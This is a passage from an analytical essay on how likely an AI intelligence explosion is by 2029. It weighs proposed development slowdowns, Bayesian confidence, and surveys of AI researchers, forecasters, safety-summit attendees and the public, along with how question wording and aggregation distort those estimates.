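The forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, and several of the people most worried about an explosion are trying to slow it. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, as Brinsa recounts. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he opposed a general pause but proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

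A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four such steps a year, or about twelve by the end of 2029, even if everything else took no time. If each step improved the models a lot, twelve could still amount to an explosion, so this rule alone would probably delay one rather than prevent it. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very rapid progress soon, also wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Measures like these could easily move an explosion past 2029.

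A 30 percent chance of such a slowdown would lower a 50 percent probability of an explosion by the end of 2029 to 35 percent. Anyone who is 95 percent sure of an explosion by then must be at least 95 percent sure that no such slowdown will happen.

High confidence in an explosion within a few years requires high confidence about politics, which seems hard to justify. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with a good record on AI earned it mostly by predicting technical progress, while politics and economics increasingly determine how AI develops. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics. Political uncertainty also makes it unwise to count on a slowdown, especially since companies and countries that agree to one will worry that their rivals won't.

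### What 95 percent would require

A very high estimate, like a very low one, has to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is unsound. Suppose an argument, if sound, would justify a 99 percent chance of an explosion by the end of 2029, and you would say 10 percent without it. To reach 95 percent overall, you have to be more than 95 percent sure that the argument is sound. Such an argument would have to rely on a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, on mostly unpublished evidence about its cause, and on the assumption that governments and companies will not intervene. If you are 50 percent sure it is sound, which seems generous, your estimate should be about 55 percent.

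A sceptic who gives an explosion before 2030 a probability below 1 percent has to meet the same standard. If they would say 10 percent without their argument, they have to be more than 90 percent sure that the argument is sound, even if a sound argument would rule out such an explosion completely. The calculation that gave 2 percent for three years is not an argument of this kind, because it spreads the probability evenly and ignores METR's findings.

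Suppose a speed-up like Anthropic's had a 40 percent chance of appearing by now if an explosion is coming by the end of 2029, and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. The Bayes factor is then 8, so someone who started at 2 percent should now be at about 14 percent, and someone who started at 10 percent should be at about 47 percent.

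## How estimates by experts, forecasters and the public compare

The two people in the last example ended up at 14 and 47 percent because they started from 2 and 10 percent. Someone with no firm opinion about AI could choose a starting point based on what other people think. Most of the groups below answered questions about part of the chain from human-level AI to a transformed world, but none gave a probability for the whole chain.

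| Group | Date | People | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | October 2023 | 1,714 | When is there an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2047 |
| AI authors | October 2023 | 774 | The same, for every occupation | 2116 |
| AI authors | October 2023 | some of 2,778 | How likely is the argument for an explosion to be broadly correct? | 41–60% |
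| AI authors | October 2023 | some of 2,778 | How likely is AI vastly better than people at all professions 2 and 30 years after human-level AI? | 10% and 60% |
| Volunteer forecasters | November 2024 to January 2025 | up to 421 | When will AI beat people at every cognitive task? | 2030 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | When is there an even chance that AI can do over 90% of jobs? | 2033 |
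| Panel of experts | April to May 2026 | at least 264, with the superforecasters | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists? | 80% |
| Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | as above | The same | 80% |
| Panel of experts | April to May 2026 | as above | Will AI matter as much by 2040 as the rise of humans? | 11% |
| Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | as above | The same | 8.5% |
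| American adults | October 2026 | national poll | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% say yes |

The AI authors' two dates come from averaging their probability curves, and the figures for 2040 are also averages. The other estimates are medians.

### What AI researchers thought in 2023

Only the AI authors answered direct questions about step B. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

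One question presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median researcher gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. This isn't quite the same as giving an explosion an even chance, because a researcher can agree that the loop *could* have this effect and still doubt that it will.

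Two other questions concerned what the world will be like after HLMI. These are the median answers:

| | 2 years after HLMI | 30 years after HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The comparison with Nielsen's estimates depends on what "rapidly" means in step B. If it means within two years, the median researcher's estimate is 0.1, the lowest p(B|A) that Nielsen considered reasonable. If it means within thirty years, the median is 0.6, well inside his range. The top row is higher than the bottom row, so some researchers seem to expect a dramatic speed-up of technology even without machines far beyond human ability, a possibility that Nielsen's three-step product leaves out.

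Opinions about step B had barely moved since the first edition of the survey in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported that edition, described explosive progress after HLMI as "possible but improbable". The medians were the same then, except that the one now at 60 percent was at 50. Opinions about step A changed much more. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. This pattern makes sense, because a chatbot that can write essays is good evidence that machines can match people but only indirect evidence that they will far surpass them.

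The 2023 answers are out of date. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 edition of the survey, and its subtitle ends "sooner than we thought". Even the 2024 answers came before AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories.

### Why 50 percent times 60 percent may not be 30 percent

Multiplying the 2023 answers gives a rough probability for step B. If HLMI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, and vastly superhuman AI has a 60 percent chance of existing thirty years after HLMI, the chance of both by 2077 is 0.5 × 0.6, or about 30 percent. If vastly superhuman AI has a 10 percent chance of existing two years after HLMI, the chance of both by 2049 is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent.

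The 30 percent leaves out some ways for step B to happen, and counting them would raise the total. For example, HLMI could arrive in 2055 and still lead to vastly superhuman AI by 2077.

But multiplying the two numbers is unsafe for another reason, which is that they describe a group and may not describe anyone in it. Suppose half of the researchers give HLMI by 2047 a 90 percent chance and the other half give it 10 percent. Suppose also that half of them give an explosion after HLMI 90 percent and half give it 30 percent. The averages are 50 and 60 percent, as in the calculation. What the researchers think about the two steps together depends on who is in which half:

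| | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who expect HLMI also expect an explosion | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% | 42% |
| Those who expect HLMI doubt an explosion | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 18% |

The same two averages are compatible with both 18 percent and 42 percent. The real survey is harder to interpret because the 50 percent is an average and the 60 percent is a median, and the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. To avoid these problems, you would have to ask each researcher about both steps, multiply each person's two numbers, and then combine the results.

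### What the forecasting panel thought in spring 2026

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Artificial general intelligence here means a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80 percent.

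The experts also said when they expected AGI, assuming that it arrives at all. Their median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Someone with exactly these views, who gives AGI an 80 percent chance of ever arriving, therefore gives it a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

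The panel also rated how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale that Nate Silver devised. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of human beings at 10. Experts gave average probabilities of 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, and superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Level 10 is the closest that any of these surveys comes to step C, and 11 percent within fourteen years is a high probability for an event that many people dismiss as nonsense.

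The public expected less than the experts and superforecasters did. If you average each person's probabilities over the levels, the experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 were at 8.06, the superforecasters at 7.89 and the public at 7.25. The public's average is closer to the level of credit cards than to that of electricity. In the nine months between the two surveys, the superforecasters had moved up by 0.39, the experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07, so the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed while the public fell further behind both.

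All these people answered six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that many people have since reconsidered their dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain. The panel might well give higher numbers today, but a few prominent people's public changes of mind don't show how far the median expert has moved.

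### People who work on AI safety

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees when there would be an even chance of AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 2033, half of the answers were between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045. Their median probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100 was 25 percent, with answers from 5 to 95 percent.

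These people have thought about advanced AI far more than most, but partly because they already expected it. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away is unlikely to make a career of preventing disasters from it, and might not be invited even if they did. One critic guessed that the guests represented only about 30 percent of the thinking in the field. Their close agreement is therefore weak evidence that 2033 is right.

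A similar problem affects a survey of volunteers who forecast AI progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the respondents' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, and their combined forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were about right. That accuracy does little to support the early date, because Epoch AI found that volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 had forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Much of their disagreement is about what happens after AI gets good at benchmarks, which can't be resolved with one year of scores.

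### Laboratories and universities

Interviews are a useful addition to numerical estimates because they can show why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at the leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits.

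Most of them described the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limited computing power and five limited data. Fifteen thought that coming up with good ideas, or recognising them, would be harder for AI than carrying out experiments.

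The clearest division was between researchers at the leading companies and academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce the rare ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance.

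Each side explained why it thought the other was wrong. Laboratory researchers said they had watched objections to AI progress fail one after another, and that their leaders encouraged them to talk about self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises. One said that anyone who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics said the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Some laboratory researchers also said that strong believers often leave universities for the laboratories.

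These explanations could all be true at once. If believers move to the companies, belief will be common there whether or not it is correct, and if universities punish speculation, academics will sound sceptical even if they aren't. In either case, what people say about an explosion would partly reflect where they work. Laboratory researchers do have the advantage of seeing results first. That makes them better informed about the next model, and perhaps the one after, but it doesn't tell them much about whether returns to research will hold up for ten more rounds of improvement.

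The interviews can't show how common any of these opinions is. Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about self-improvement or presented work at related workshops, and let participants recommend others. They invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed. This method is good for collecting arguments, but a researcher who considers the subject silly would probably not have been invited, or would have declined.

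A survey of AI researchers by a team at University College London suggests a different pattern. The team writes in Tech Brew (2025) that "distance lends enchantment" in AI and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain than prominent commentators. Most of the researchers surveyed don't build the largest models, so both findings can be right. People outside the field may be the most easily impressed and ordinary researchers the most cautious, while the small group at the leading companies may be more confident than ordinary researchers.

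### What the polls measure

Recent polls of the American public mostly measure what people want. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent think the speed is about right, and 8 percent think it is too slow. About eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

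None of this measures how probable the public thinks a singularity is. A truck driver quoted by Ortutay and Sanders was worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could think AI is moving much too fast and still put the probability of superhuman machines at 1 percent, while someone else could think an intelligence explosion is nearly certain and look forward to it.

The same is true when researchers answer this type of question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But a person who gives a catastrophe a 5 percent chance could favour a slowdown as easily as a person who gives it 50 percent.

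### The same event, 69 years apart

Wording can matter more than who answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two events should happen at nearly the same time. These are the dates by which the researchers saw an even chance:

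| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon or a priest may make full automation harder to believe than just reading the words "every task". Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that no disaster would interrupt science, though a few decades is a lot of extra delay to allow for possible disasters.

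Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. A randomly chosen half of the researchers received years and gave probabilities, and the other half received probabilities and gave years. For HLMI, the first group's answers implied an even chance in 34 years and the second group's in 17.

Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median answer was 5 percent when people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. When they gave it as "1 in X", with the chances of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Extinction is a different event from the singularity, but anyone who reports that most people give the singularity a one-in-a-million or one-in-twenty chance should first check how the question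 was asked.

Asking people what worries them most does not show how probable they think an outcome is. In the University College London survey, only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as a sign that researchers' concerns are more immediate than talk of extinction suggests. But between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These results are compatible, because a researcher can give such outcomes a 10 percent chance and still worry most about a more immediate problem.

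The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gave only three combinations of year and probability, so Grace and colleagues had to fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement. Averaging can also produce a forecast that nobody holds. If half of a group is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2035 and the other half is certain that it will arrive after 2100, the average curve stays at 50 percent from 2035 to 2100.

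These effects make it hard to read much into small changes between surveys. In 2012 and 2013, the median answer from four groups of experts was that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. Ten years later, after major advances in AI, the corresponding date in the much larger survey of AI authors was 2047. In between, the dates moved later and then earlier again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares answers from people who responded in both 2016 and 2019, so a change in who answered can't explain why their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076 during three years of fast progress.

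### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to a panel of experts and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, although the question had not asked for that probability.

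The share of votes you expect an outcome to get is different from the probability that it will happen. If you expect a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote, you may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win. A panel member might think there is a 60 percent chance of progress so fast that 95 percent of the panel will call it rapid, and a 40 percent chance of progress so slow that only 5 percent will. When asked for the expected share, this member could give the most likely figure, 95 percent, or the average, which is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5, or 59 percent. A member who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23 percent while giving rapid progress no chance.

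Readers pointed this out, and the institute had corrected its report by early December. The corrected version is accurate but much less useful, because nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from their answers. The spring 2026 question about AGI avoids the mistake by asking for a probability. However, it asks how likely a panel is to agree, and a panel can argue about definitions for years after AGI arrives.

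### Who answers

About 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the 2023 survey. Those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, but in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives good reasons to think this didn't affect the results much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey. Researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of superhuman machines gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar disaster, 5 percent, as everyone else. The University College London survey was 53 percent larger, but only 4 percent of the people contacted responded.

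Some bias remains, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others did but were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. These researchers may still doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. Interview participants who knew the Chinese AI community reported widespread scepticism about one, and a professor from China said that companies there mainly want to use AI to make money.

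Even a large, representative sample can't make up for respondents' lack of knowledge. AI researchers know how to train models, but few have studied the economics of research or practised forecasting. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are very reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that need closer study.

### How much weight to give each group

Philosophers who study disagreement often use the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads what each person owes, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. David Christensen, who made the example well known, thinks both should become much less confident and take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. On this "conciliatory" view, you can't dismiss your friend's answer just because you got a different one, since your own calculation is also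 in doubt. You need an independent reason, such as your friend having drunk more wine. "Steadfast" philosophers reply that if you did the sum correctly, you may keep your answer.

If a sceptic puts the probability of a singularity at 2 percent and a laboratory researcher puts it at 60 percent, neither can treat the other's figure as an obvious slip, because there is no separate check on the forecasts. When friends split a bill, the total provides such a check. If a friend says your share is $450 and the whole bill was $300, you can reject that figure rather than meet in the middle.

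Both sides in the interviews offered independent reasons to distrust the other. Companies need investors, which is a reason to discount what their staff say. Universities are hostile to speculation, so their professors' silence is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Neither reason justifies ignoring either side. Like Nielsen's sceptic and enthusiast, the two sides should move their estimates towards each other if they are otherwise equally good judges. But someone who has seen unpublished results knows more about the next year, so an outsider should defer to them more about that than about the next fifty years.

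Unlike either friend, a non-expert hasn't worked out the bill, so they have no answer of their own to be steadfast about. They have to combine other people's answers, and the number of people matters less than it seems to. If ten diners copy the same sum from one friend, they count as one opinion. Thousands of AI researchers who read the same papers count as more than one opinion, but far fewer than thousands.

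If we ignore differences between definitions, the AI authors put the probability of human-level AI by 2050 at about 50 percent, the panel's experts at about 40, and the superforecasters at about 42. The safety leaders would probably say about 90. Weighting these groups at 40, 25, 25 and 10 percent gives an average of about 50 percent. Leaving out the safety leaders lowers it to 45. Keeping them but using the AI authors' answer about occupations instead of tasks, which would be perhaps 20 percent by 2050, lowers it more, to about 38 percent.

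For step A, it seems best to give most of the weight to the AI authors and the panel, without worrying much about the exact shares. The panel deserves more weight than its size suggests because its answers are newer and it includes forecasters with good track records, although those forecasters have underestimated AI before.

Step B is harder. The AI authors' 10 and 60 percent are the only direct estimates from a large group, so they are a reasonable place to start, but most of those authors hadn't studied the question, and they answered three years ago. The arguments of people who have studied it, in laboratories and outside, should count for more than their estimates. It's reasonable to move away from the survey medians if an argument about computing power or returns to research convinces you, but probably not if you can't follow the argument. For step C, the economists know most about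 how new technology spreads, but no more than anyone else about what machines far beyond human ability could do.

The public's opinion deserves very little weight as a forecast of technology, but it matters more as evidence about politics. An explosion won't happen if governments prevent it, and governments are more likely to try when 64 percent of voters think AI is moving too fast. Someone who put the chance of a lasting slowdown at 10 percent because they thought no electorate would demand one has a reason to raise that number, and so to lower their probability for step B.
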